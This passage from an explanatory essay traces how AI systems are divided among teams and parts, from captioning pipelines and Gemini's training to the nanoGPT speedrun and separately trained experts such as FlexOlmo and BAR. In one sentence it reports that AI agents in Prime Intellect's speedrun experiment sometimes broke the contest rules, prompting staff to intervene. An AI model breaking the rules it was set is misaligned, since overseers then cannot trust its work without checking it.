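| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The language model could not always make a sensible sentence from the correct words, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people removed the computer, the caption described a person, because the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely.

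The effect on the average was small, though, since the difference between 57.8% and 57.1% is seven pictures in a thousand. Most corrections helped, and the gains from correcting the three parts one at a time add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. In this system, coupling made individual failures hard to explain, but improving parts separately was still useful.

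The study also shows an advantage of the older design, in which people could correct the parts because the parts exchanged words and sentences. Bolt Beranek and Newman could use people in place of missing speech components in the 1970s for the same reason. If the parts had exchanged lists of numbers learned during joint training, nobody could have done the detector's job by hand. The designers had assumed that the detector most needed work, but the experiment showed that the ranker did.

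Retraining the later parts does not always solve the problem. In Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, a "self-defeating improvement" is a change that improves one model and harms a later one even after engineers retrain the later one. Their analysis can be written with *f* and *g* again. Let *R* be the average final error and *R*\* the lowest error anyone could achieve from the original input. For a given *f*, let *g*\* be the best possible second part and *g*° the best one of the type that the second team trains. Then

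$$R(g \circ f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(g^* \circ f) - R^*}_{\text{information } f \text{ loses}} + \underbrace{R(g^\circ \circ f) - R(g^* \circ f)}_{\text{limits of } g\text{'s design}} + \underbrace{R(g \circ f) - R(g^\circ \circ f)}_{\text{limits of } g\text{'s training}}.$$

Improving *f* on its own target can increase any of these terms. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, leaving a later model unable to identify breeds. A more accurate *f* may also produce a pattern too complicated for a simple *g* to use, or one that *g* could use only with more training examples than its team has. The researchers found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of images.

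Joint training would address many of these failures, but companies often can't do it. A model may belong to an outside supplier, or thousands of other models may depend on it. Some models need an update every few hours, while others are too expensive to retrain that often. In such cases, the parts still depend on each other as they do in a learned system, but engineers can't use the usual method for tuning them together.

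Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 Microsoft engineers and managers and received survey replies from 551 employees. They concluded that models are harder to keep separate than ordinary software modules. Even when separate teams write the code, the teams have to work closely together to train and maintain the system, which an interface is supposed to make unnecessary. In their example, a company that wanted to combine a language model for English with one for ordering pizza would, at the time, have had to develop and train the two together. Modern assistants can discuss pizza in English or French mainly because their makers trained one model on all of this material.

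Some of Microsoft's engineers still pursued modularity, using conventional layers of software to make errors easier to trace in systems with many models. Staff with the most AI experience mentioned difficulties in integrating AI into larger systems 62% less often than staff with the least, but they mentioned difficulties in updating, evaluating and releasing models almost four times as often. Amershi and colleagues think experienced people may get the harder jobs, so the survey does not show that these problems grow with experience.

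### Parts made of mathematics

Engineers in this period did share modules on a very large scale. These modules were mathematical operations that could be used in almost any system, whereas Hearsay-II's had corresponded to kinds of expertise, such as grammar.

Automatic-differentiation libraries made this possible. They carry out the calculations for backpropagation, so engineers no longer have to derive them by hand for each new design. Google used one called TensorFlow to train its translation system. Each operation in such a library comes with two rules. The first computes the operation's output from its input. The second takes the effect of that output on the final error and uses it to calculate how the input and the operation's own adjustable numbers affect that error. Someone who supplies both rules can add a new operation without knowing what the rest of the network does.

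This is an excellent interface by Parnas's standards, and it let ideas move quickly between fields. Google's researchers found that ordinary stacks of the layers they used worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. They solved the problem by adding each layer's input to its output, a technique that had already worked in image recognition. Their method of dividing rare words into pieces came from a speech recogniser for Japanese and Korean.

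The interface covers a layer's code but not what the layer has learned. An engineer can replace one type of layer with another in a few lines, but must then retrain the network. Whether the replacement helps also depends on the other layers. Amodei and colleagues tested batch normalisation, a standard operation that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, in speech recognition networks. It reduced the error rate from 10.8% to 9.5% in a network with seven recurrent layers (layers that carry information along the recording), but increased it from 13.6% to 14.4% in a network with only one.

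Shared benchmarks gave separate groups another way to work independently. For English-to-French translation, a public benchmark supplied 36 million sentence pairs for training and a fixed set of news articles for testing. A group could build its system however it liked and still compare it with everyone else's. But the benchmark compared whole systems, so it encouraged groups to compete on complete designs and gave them little reason to agree on parts. The scores could also mislead. Bottou noted that some 2014 captioning systems had higher BLEU scores than people did.

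Reusable pretrained encoders came closest to the older idea of a module, because they contained learned knowledge. Bottou gives the example of recognising a million different people, when there may be only a few labelled photographs of each. Examples are much easier to collect for a related task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person, because two faces in one photograph usually belong to different people and faces in successive frames of a video often belong to the same person. A network trained on this task learns a way of describing faces. Another team can reuse it and needs much less data of its own.

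Such an encoder still has only a weak contract. Amershi and colleagues found that reusing a trained model is straightforward when the new data resemble the old. If the subject is different, or even if the input format is slightly different, a team may have to collect new examples and retrain the model, which can take as much work and expertise as building it did.

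## 2020 to 2026: many researchers working on one model

Since about 2020, the leading laboratories have concentrated on a few very large networks, and hundreds of people may contribute to each one. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of three leaders of its Gemini models, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 (*Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*) that he belonged to about 120 chat rooms about Gemini. A room might have seven people working on a narrow topic, or a large group working on data. Contributors can work in parallel on nearly everything that goes into the network, but one long training run then combines it all into a single set of numbers.

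### What passes between teams

Laboratories arrange the work differently, but most of it falls into five stages.

| Stage | Work | What other teams receive |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting and filtering text, code and images, and choosing how much of each to use | A dataset |
| Architecture | Designing the network and the method of adjusting its numbers | Code and settings |
| Pretraining | Training the network to predict the data | A checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's numbers) |
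| Later training | Teaching the network to follow instructions and solve problems | A new checkpoint |
| Evaluation | Testing the result | Scores |

Checkpoints and code are good interfaces in that a team can load a checkpoint and continue training it without knowing how another team produced it. But nobody can guarantee how good the finished model will be from a single dataset or piece of code, because the model's quality depends on all the data and code together.

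Scores therefore lead to work in other stages. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview by Latent Space, Dean says Google keeps some of its tests private so that the answers can't leak into the training data. He likes a new test to start with scores of 10% to 30%, which leaves room to improve. When a model does badly, researchers might add more specialised data or change the architecture. Google's wish for models that could read very long documents, for example, led to architectural changes in Gemini 1.5.

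Marin, an openly run project, lets outsiders help develop a language model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, point out that Marin still merges everyone's work into one undivided model. Someone who improves its chemistry data has no separate chemistry part to update and can only use the data to train the whole network further.

### Where the division leaks

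The choice of data is the clearest example of how one team's work affects the others'. Suppose a laboratory can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the languages team adds a trillion tokens, the laboratory must remove a trillion others or pay for a run that is 10% longer. Even with the longer run, the network has to fit more knowledge into the same number of parameters.

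Dean told Patel that adding multilingual data to Gemini might mean including less code, which would make the model worse at programming. A year later he said that Google would love to add data from 200 more languages, but that this would displace other abilities. He said the model would still be good at Python, because the data would contain plenty of it, but might get worse at a less common programming language such as Perl. He gave no measurements, but he has seen many of these decisions. The languages team and the programming team share limited room in the training data, much as the parts of Brooks's imaginary aircraft shared a weight limit.

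Later training can't easily undo such choices about data. Dean says that Google probably leaves out some of the available text in Somali and Amharic, and that including more would improve the model in those languages. A team with the finished checkpoint could train it on the missing text, but he thinks some kinds of specialised knowledge need a hundred billion or even a trillion tokens of training. The extra training may also weaken the model's other abilities. Dean says that training Gemini heavily on robotics data, for example, may make it better at robotics but worse at translation.

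The architecture imposes limits too. In the standard design, each token can draw on every other, so this step takes about a hundred times as much computation when the text is ten times as long. Dean doubts that anyone can get from a million tokens to a trillion just by scaling up the existing method. A team working on later training can teach a model to use long documents better, but it can't change how fast the computation grows with length.

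Even the chips are coupled to the network design. Google makes its own chips, and they run faster if they do arithmetic with fewer digits. Shazeer told Patel that a researcher designing a network would reject low precision because it is irritating and adds risk, and that a chip designer who asked the researcher what to build would get the same answer. Someone has to consider the chip and the network together to see that the model might run three times as fast.

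Mistakes are also hard to trace to a team. Neural networks tolerate a lot of error, so a bug or a faulty machine may make the finished model only slightly worse, without anyone noticing. Shazeer added that researchers sometimes make a discovery because a bug improves the model.

### A hundred teams

When Patel asked about models that keep improving without a fresh start for each generation, Dean said he would like people to develop pieces of a model somewhat independently. Gemini already used a mixture of experts, in which a small learned router sends each part of the input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. But these experts were all the same size, and the paths through them merged again very quickly. Dean imagined a less regular structure, with perhaps many layers for a hard kind of problem and a single layer for an easy one.

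With a modular model, a few people who cared about Southeast Asian languages could collect excellent data, train a module on it and connect it to the larger model. Another group could do the same for reasoning about Haskell programs. A hundred teams at Google could work on the model at once, along with people around the world. Dean said that at the time, many people prepared the algorithms and data, but everything then went into a "monolithic process" of pretraining.

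Shazeer thought this would be "so nice", but he saw a reason to start from scratch, because the field was still progressing rapidly and it was important to find out which methods to use next. He said the best way to do that was often to compare one complete training run with another, which was less exciting but led to rapid progress.

For example, researchers might want to compare a new method of adjusting a network's numbers with an old one. If they try the new method on a network already trained with the old one, the result depends partly on how well the new method suits that network. Training a separate network from the beginning with each method removes that influence.

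Dean answered that a system of versions could also allow controlled comparisons. Researchers would freeze the rest of the model, replace only the Haskell module with a new variant, and see which version did better. Shazeer partly agreed, saying that research might actually go faster if improving one piece cost much less than training the whole system. Dean added that more people could work in parallel, and Shazeer suggested they figure it out and do it next.

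Dean's comparison shows whether a new Haskell module improves the present model, while Shazeer's shows which recipe would make a better next model. In Dean's system, the modules would be easy to improve, but the shared part, like the published photograph network in the captioning example, would be hard to improve because learned parts are entangled.

Patel raised a version of this problem when he asked what would happen to the modules if Shazeer invented a better architecture. Dean suggested distillation, training a new network to imitate an old one's outputs. Each module could have a large version and a small version that was continually trained to imitate it. Once the small version had caught up, the laboratory would delete the large one, then add capacity to the small one and train it on more data. This could happen in a thousand places at once. Google had already built software, called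 Pathways, that could update different pieces of a model at different times. It used Pathways to train Gemini, but without these features.

Earlier in the same interview, Shazeer mentioned a weakness of his method. At the largest scale, a laboratory does "N = 1 experiments", in which it trains one model and has nothing comparable to judge it against. Researchers then try to work out why the model did or didn't succeed. Clean comparisons come from smaller models, and the laboratory has to hope that they still hold for the large one. Shazeer's argument is explicitly about a period of rapid progress, so it is compatible with the maturity claim. If progress slowed, a laboratory would have less reason to keep starting again.

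Dean still wanted modules in February 2026, when he told Latent Space it would be nice to have 200 languages, a robotics model and a healthcare module that could be "knitted together". But he also said that general models would beat specialised ones in most cases. Google first approached International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a system that translated them for a proof checker, plus a separate model for geometry. The next year it used a single model, roughly the one it offered to customers, with somewhat more computing time to reason.

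One of the interviewers, Alessio Fanelli, asked how many tokens of medical data a specialised healthcare model would need to outpace a general model that keeps improving. Dean didn't give a number, but said that many healthcare organisations have data that Google can't use. A model trained for one of them on its own records might be better than a general model trained on public data. Healthcare seems a stronger case for a separate module than languages or Haskell, because Google could not get the same result by changing its own data mixture.

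### Whether improvements add up

Dean's hundred teams would be useful only if their improvements worked together. Laboratories already face this problem with the many changes researchers propose to code and data. Dean and Shazeer described how Google handles it. Researchers try ideas on small models, ideally in experiments that take an hour or two, and test the promising ones on larger models. Someone then combines the ideas that worked to see whether they still help.

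Patel asked how often they don't. "It happens 50% of the time," said Shazeer. This was an offhand estimate, but Dean agreed that there can be unexpected interactions, for example between a better way of reading in video and a better way of updating the model's parameters.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why people building transformers had adopted so few of the improvements proposed by other researchers. The group, most of them at Google, tried more than 40 modifications to a standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings the same, with a few exceptions, and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They tested each network on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation.

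Most of the modifications gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were generally small changes, or made the network larger or slower, or came from people who had used the same codebase as Narang's group. This last pattern suggests that an improvement may depend on details of the surrounding code that its inventors didn't think to mention.

Narang and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that they had reproduced the modifications incorrectly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new code was right. The other was that the modifications needed different settings, so they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Nearly all of them still fell short.

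Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and a network of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified network three times from different random starting points to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. After they corrected for the number of modifications tested, only two improved the score by clearly more than chance variation. The best raised it from 48.3% to 49.2%, and five modifications made the network clearly worse.

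HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had succeeded in the smaller network, then failed in a network of 3 billion parameters. In each of three attempts, training broke down after roughly 3,000 steps. The larger network had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one, and HybridNorm normalises part of each layer in a way that lets the numbers inside the network grow from layer to layer.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a few combinations. Two changes to the attention mechanism raised the smaller network's score by 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points when used separately, but by only 0.2 when used together. In the larger network, the separate gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points, and the gain from both together was 1.2. These are mostly single runs, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance, but the two gains show no sign of adding up.

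Their results are more encouraging about whether a change helps at all. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the unmodified network of that size, although they ranked differently than at the smaller size. However, the group trained the larger unmodified network only once, and if that run was unlucky, all seven modifications would look better than they are.

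The experiment also shows why a team can't judge a modification by the loss alone. The loss, the usual measure during pretraining, is lower when the network predicts unseen text better. One modification, Sigmoid Attention, made the loss only 2.4% worse but reduced the average test score by 16 points.

### Gains that depend on size

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured improvements by the computation they save. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the computation, its gain is 2. When improvements are independent, their gains should multiply:

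$$G_{\text{together}} = G_1 \times G_2 \times \cdots \times G_n.$$

The researchers started from a small modern transformer and undid historical improvements, first one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9, presumably because some of the improvements overlap. For instance, if two changes both make training more stable, the second helps less once the first is in place.

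They also found that the most important improvement, replacing an older kind of network called an LSTM with the transformer, helped more in larger projects. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Most other changes they tested helped about the same amount at every size they tried.

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more data. The 3,360 figure is extrapolated, since their largest network had only 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, most of the progress came from changes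 that a team testing on small models could easily have undervalued.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula. Let *A* be the quality of the available methods, *T* the computation used for training and *C* the resulting capability:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If *T* is 5, raising *A* from 3 to 5 raises *C* from 15 to 25. Raising *A* to 10 achieves nothing until the laboratory also gets more computation. The paper suggests another reason for the pattern: researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building larger and larger ones. In that case, there may be good methods for small models that nobody has looked for.

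### A contest with a fixed target

The modded-nanoGPT speedrun is one setting where strangers have combined their improvements very successfully. Keller Jordan runs this public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible. Every entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, some of which are below.

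| Record (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|
| 45 | Starting program |
| 31.4 | Better settings and a new way to represent the positions of words |
| 24.9 | Muon, a new method of adjusting the parameters |
| 15.2 | Several changes to the network |
| 12.0 | A newer version of the software library PyTorch |
| 10.8 | Separate tables for input words and output words |
| 7.8 | Less precise arithmetic |

By May 2026, after 81 records, the time was down to about 82 seconds, roughly 33 times faster than at the start. The contest avoids the problem of combining improvements by making each contestant start from the current record. To set a new record, a contestant has to find a change that helps on top of all the previous ones, and repeated runs have to show that the improvement wasn't luck. The contestants don't need to agree on any interfaces because they take turns improving one complete program.

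This works because a run takes only minutes and anyone can judge it by a single number. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a contributor who made most of that improvement in 2025 without a job in AI or any colleagues in the field. The post also gives an odd example of coupling. The program used a set of 64 numbers to control the strength of various connections, and it ran noticeably faster when the contributor changed the size of the set to either 56 or 72, perhaps because of how the processors read memory.

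As the program improved, it became harder to change. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes about two dozen attempts by three Yale students, most of which made things worse. Several promising methods of adjusting the parameters need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, but the whole run took 1,440. Starting with shorter texts made each step faster, but the software had to recompile the program each time the length changed, which took more time than the method saved. The students also let training adjust how sharply each part of the network's attention mechanism focused, but every value returned to about where it had been because the existing settings already worked well.

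The students' one success was an addition to the attention mechanism, whose output partly repeats information the network already has about the current word. They let each of 36 units in the mechanism learn how much of this repetition to remove. Each unit started by removing none, so the program initially behaved exactly as before. With this addition, the network reached the target in 30 fewer steps, which saved about 0.6 seconds.

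djdumpling's explanation is that a replacement has to beat a component that people have spent months tuning, while an addition only has to beat nothing. The components around it have also been tuned to fit the old one. This helps explain how a program can absorb improvements from dozens of strangers and still do badly on the replacement test for a module.

Some of the changes were useful elsewhere. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that many recent improvements to his program nanochat originated in the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). With them he could match OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, while training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Muon was also used to train Kimi K2, a much larger model. People chose which changes to adopt, so these examples don't show what share of the speedrun's improvements would work elsewhere.

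### AI agents as contributors

A contest with an inexpensive test and a clear score also suits AI agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the speedrun as evidence on how much agents can accelerate AI research, because their contributions can be compared with people's. According to *Aster* (2026), the Aster system was the third AI system to contribute to the record. It reduced the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting some of the code that runs on the processors.

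In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment on the training of a small language model for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. In this small test, the changes worked together and carried over to another model size to some extent. His plan for larger models is to have agents tune small models and move the best ideas up to larger ones, which resembles what Google's researchers already did by hand. He acknowledged that this would be much more complex for a frontier model than for his 630-line program, but called the rest "just engineering".

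Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on a version of the contest where the network and data are fixed and the aim is to reach the target in as few steps as possible. The agents completed some 10,000 runs over about two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result.

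The agents were very good at trying different settings and combining methods that people had published, but much weaker at finding new methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Its staff also intervened about 100 times, often just to check progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

The agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing any, and Prime Intellect concluded that they didn't have a good idea of how the components interacted. Near the end, Claude Code thoroughly tested removals and found that some parts of its program were doing harm. Removing these and readjusting some settings saved about 20 steps. Better models have since replaced the ones both agents used, so these weaknesses may already be smaller.

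Agents have clearly made experiments easier to run. They also made it easier to combine improvements in this contest, but largely because they could try so many combinations. Each run used about 1.4 hours of a single processor's time, so an agent could find out by trial which changes clashed. A laboratory can't do that with a frontier model, because one run may occupy thousands of processors for months. It can run trials on smaller models, but these can be misleading, as they were with HybridNorm. When Patel asked about automating research, Shazeer made the same exception: "The one thing that doesn't speed up is experiments at the largest scale."

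## 2022 to 2026: parts of a model trained separately and joined

Contestants in the speedrun never have to join work that two people did separately, but a laboratory would if it built a model from the separate pieces Dean wanted. Since 2022, several groups have tried training parts of a network, or whole copies of it, separately and then joining them. Their methods differ mainly in what the teams must agree on before they start.

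### Averaging parameters

The simplest way to join two trained networks of the same design is to average them. Each network is a long list of numbers, so a program can average the numbers at each position in the lists. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took several copies of one trained network, trained each copy further with different settings, and averaged the copies. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) recounts that the average could be more accurate than a single network while needing no more computation to run.

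Averaging networks usually fails if they started from different random numbers. A network with only two internal units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input by its own number and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs.

| | Unit 1 multiplies by | Unit 2 multiplies by | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
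| Network B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually ruins them, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to differences in the order of their units. For example, two networks can both compute the absolute value of a number perfectly and differ only in the order of their units, yet averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and layers in language models have thousands of units. Copies of one trained network avoid the problem because their units are already in the same order.

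Researchers have also tried reordering the networks' units to match before averaging. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that, with the right reordering, networks from different starting points would be about as easy to average as copies of one network.

Averaging separately trained models can fail even when they started as copies of the same model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that scored 31.3 out of 100 across a range of tests. They trained copies separately on mathematics, code, software tool use and safety, then averaged them. The averaged model scored 36.9 when the copies had only fairly short training, but 6.5 when the training included large collections of text on some of the subjects. They suspect that the longer training moved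 the copies too far apart.

Even when averaging works, the resulting model has no separate mathematics part. If the mathematics team improves its copy, someone has to compute the average again, which may change every other ability.

### Why ordinary experts are not modules

A mixture of experts keeps its parts separate. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, in which a token draws on other tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token alone. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer computes

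$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight that the router gives it. Only the *k* experts with the largest weights run on each token, which saves computation. If *k* is 2 and the router gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to experts 5 and 9, the output is 0.7 times the output of expert 5 plus 0.3 times the output of expert 9.

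Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard mixture of experts, and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The name "expert" suggests a division by subject, such as medicine or law, which would let different teams maintain different experts. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a health article, which the standard model groups with any other text that contains words like "the" and "your".

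Such a model performs worse without most of its experts, even on a single subject. The standard model had 128 experts per layer and used eight for each token. Keeping only the 32 that a subject used most lowered scores on that subject's tests by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only 16 lowered them by about 15.

As with the two captioning networks, joint training lets each part take whatever role reduces the final error. Designers usually also add a penalty for using some experts much more than others. Calculating this penalty over a few documents at a time pushes the network to spread each document across many experts. A medical team would then have no particular expert to improve, and changing any expert would affect how the network handles texts on every subject.

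### FlexOlmo: experts trained beside an anchor

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of experts that organisations could build together without sharing their data. The design was meant for organisations such as hospitals, which have useful text but cannot legally give it to a model's developer. Most of the researchers worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory.

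The method starts with a public model. Ai2 used a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained on a trillion tokens of web text. A contributing organisation downloads this model and copies the feed-forward network in each layer, so that each layer has two identical experts. It then trains only the new copies on its own data, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The original experts stay in use during training, so the new ones learn to work with them. Since every organisation uses the same frozen model, experts that have never been in the same network should still work together.

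Each organisation also makes an entry for the router, a list of numbers *r*ᵢ. It starts by passing a sample of its documents through a published program that turns text into numbers, and averages the results. Training then adjusts the entry along with the expert. To score a token, the router multiplies each number in *r*ᵢ by the matching number in *x* and adds up the products. The new expert is preferred to the public one when

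$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{public}} \cdot x.$$

The number *b*ᵢ is negative, so it lowers the new expert's score. Shi and colleagues added it because training compares each new expert only with the public one, while the finished router compares all the experts with each other.

Joining the experts means placing them side by side in each layer and stacking their entries to form the router. This needs no further training, and deleting an organisation's expert and entry is enough to remove its contribution. If the organisations can identify public documents that resemble their private ones, they can also use those public documents to adjust the router slightly.

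The group first tested a version with a public expert and one expert each for mathematics, code and educational text. The scores below are averages over eight groups of tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best average of the parameters | 42.2 |
| Weighted average of separate models' outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, with experts trained without the anchor beside them | 38.8 |
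| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with the router adjusted on public text | 47.8 |
| Joint training on half the data, with equal computation | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, with twice the computation | 51.5 |

The score falls by about eight points without training beside the anchor. Separate training did slightly better than joint training for the same amount of computation, but joint training on all the data did best. A larger version of FlexOlmo with seven added experts scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for averaging outputs.

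FlexOlmo has an advantage in the comparison with the public model, because its larger version uses 20 billion parameters for each token and the public model uses 7 billion. The abstract reports an average relative gain of 41%, but the average scores rise by 24% in the larger version and 30% in the smaller one.

Joining the experts preserved performance in mathematics but not in code. The mathematics expert scored 50.4 on mathematics by itself, and the joined model scored 50.7. On code, the score fell from 22.4 for the code expert to 17.3 for the joined model. Removing the news expert made the joined model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks, so in that respect the experts behave like modules.

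Shi and colleagues ran these tests without outside organisations. They simulated seven data owners by collecting news, Reddit posts, academic papers and similar material, and they trained all the experts themselves. Real contributors might prepare their data less consistently.

Contributors would also want to know how much of their data the finished expert reveals. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the joined model the beginning of each, and had it generate ten continuations. It closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that data. The router entry could also leak information. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the entry starts as an average description of the private documents, and proposes blending in public ones. Some information would still leak, because the entry has to describe the data well enough to attract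 the right tokens.

### BAR: extending the method to later training

FlexOlmo's experts learn mostly from ordinary text. Morrison and colleagues, many of them also at Ai2, found that FlexOlmo's method did not work for later stages of training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The researchers first kept all the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, the mathematics expert's rewards did not rise. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than a model with no tool training. It needed to learn new tokens for calling a tool, but the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back were frozen. They think that a model's knowledge is mostly in its feed-forward networks, while changes in behaviour also require changes to attention.

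Their revised method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), freezes fewer of the shared layers as training proceeds. They all stay frozen while an expert trains on a large collection of text about its subject. The team unfreezes the layers that read and write tokens when the expert trains on example answers, and all the shared layers during reinforcement learning.

Each team therefore ends up with its own version of the shared layers. To join the experts, Morrison and colleagues average these versions, which had little or no measurable effect on the experts' performance in their own subjects. They then train only the router, using 5% of the example answers from all the subjects.

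That last step loses one of FlexOlmo's advantages, because whoever trains the router needs some of every team's data. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models*, which draws on a survey of 29 methods for combining separately trained experts, treats data access as a main factor in which methods are usable.

The group tested BAR by adding experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training. The overall score is the average of seven categories, four of which are shown.

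| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Experts trained without an anchor | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| Whole model retrained, final stages only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Whole model retrained, including subject texts | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

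BAR came within 1.4 points of full retraining, although it has more than three times as many parameters as the retrained model. It was clearly weaker at code, where it scored almost ten points lower. The experts trained without an anchor did better at mathematics but much worse at code, so the anchor seems to make experts easier to join but limit how far each one can specialise.

The chat score fell by about ten points, although chat was not one of the new subjects. Each of the four experts had already lost at least six points on chat when tested with only the anchor, even though the original feed-forward networks were still present and frozen. The retrained models lost about five points, so the new training data may explain part of the decline.

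The experts were also less self-contained than their names suggest. The mathematics expert and the anchor scored 55.8 on mathematics as a pair. But when the joined model could use only two of its five experts for each token, the score fell to 23.4, and it recovered only when four were active. Either the router often picks the wrong pair or the experts depend on each other through the shared layers.

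Upgrading an expert worked well, though. The group replaced an older code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. Only the new expert and the router needed training. This is close to passing the replacement test, at least when one group makes both versions.

The saving grows with the number of subjects. Suppose it costs one unit to train a model on one subject. A laboratory that retrains on everything whenever it adds a subject pays one unit for the first, two for the second, and so on. For *n* subjects the total costs are

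$$\text{retraining: } 1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{separate experts: } n.$$

With ten subjects, that is 55 units compared with 10. The real saving is somewhat smaller because training an expert beside an anchor takes more compute than training an ordinary model of the anchor's size.

Teams also have to share some training data, because a team that trains only on its own subject can improve the model in that subject but make it worse in others. A mathematics expert trained only on mathematical example answers scored 25.8 overall, below the original model. It scored 36.8 when its training also included the general examples that had helped train the original.

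### The Danish project

Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish, has tried to adapt FlexOlmo for use by institutions. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), many of the hospitals, universities, public bodies and small companies that would benefit from such models have data they cannot share. The project aims to let users download experts for the languages and subjects they need and run the resulting model on their own computers.

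Each FlexOlmo expert adds 4.3 billion parameters, so a model with dozens of contributors would need far more memory than these institutions' computers usually have. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a way to make the experts smaller.

They subtracted the anchor's parameters from each expert's and approximated the resulting table of changes as the product of two smaller tables. For example, a table with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 40 million numbers. Multiplying a 4,000-by-64 table by a 64-by-10,000 table gives a table of the same shape, but the two smaller tables contain only 896,000 numbers in total. The 64 is called the rank, and a higher rank preserves more detail.

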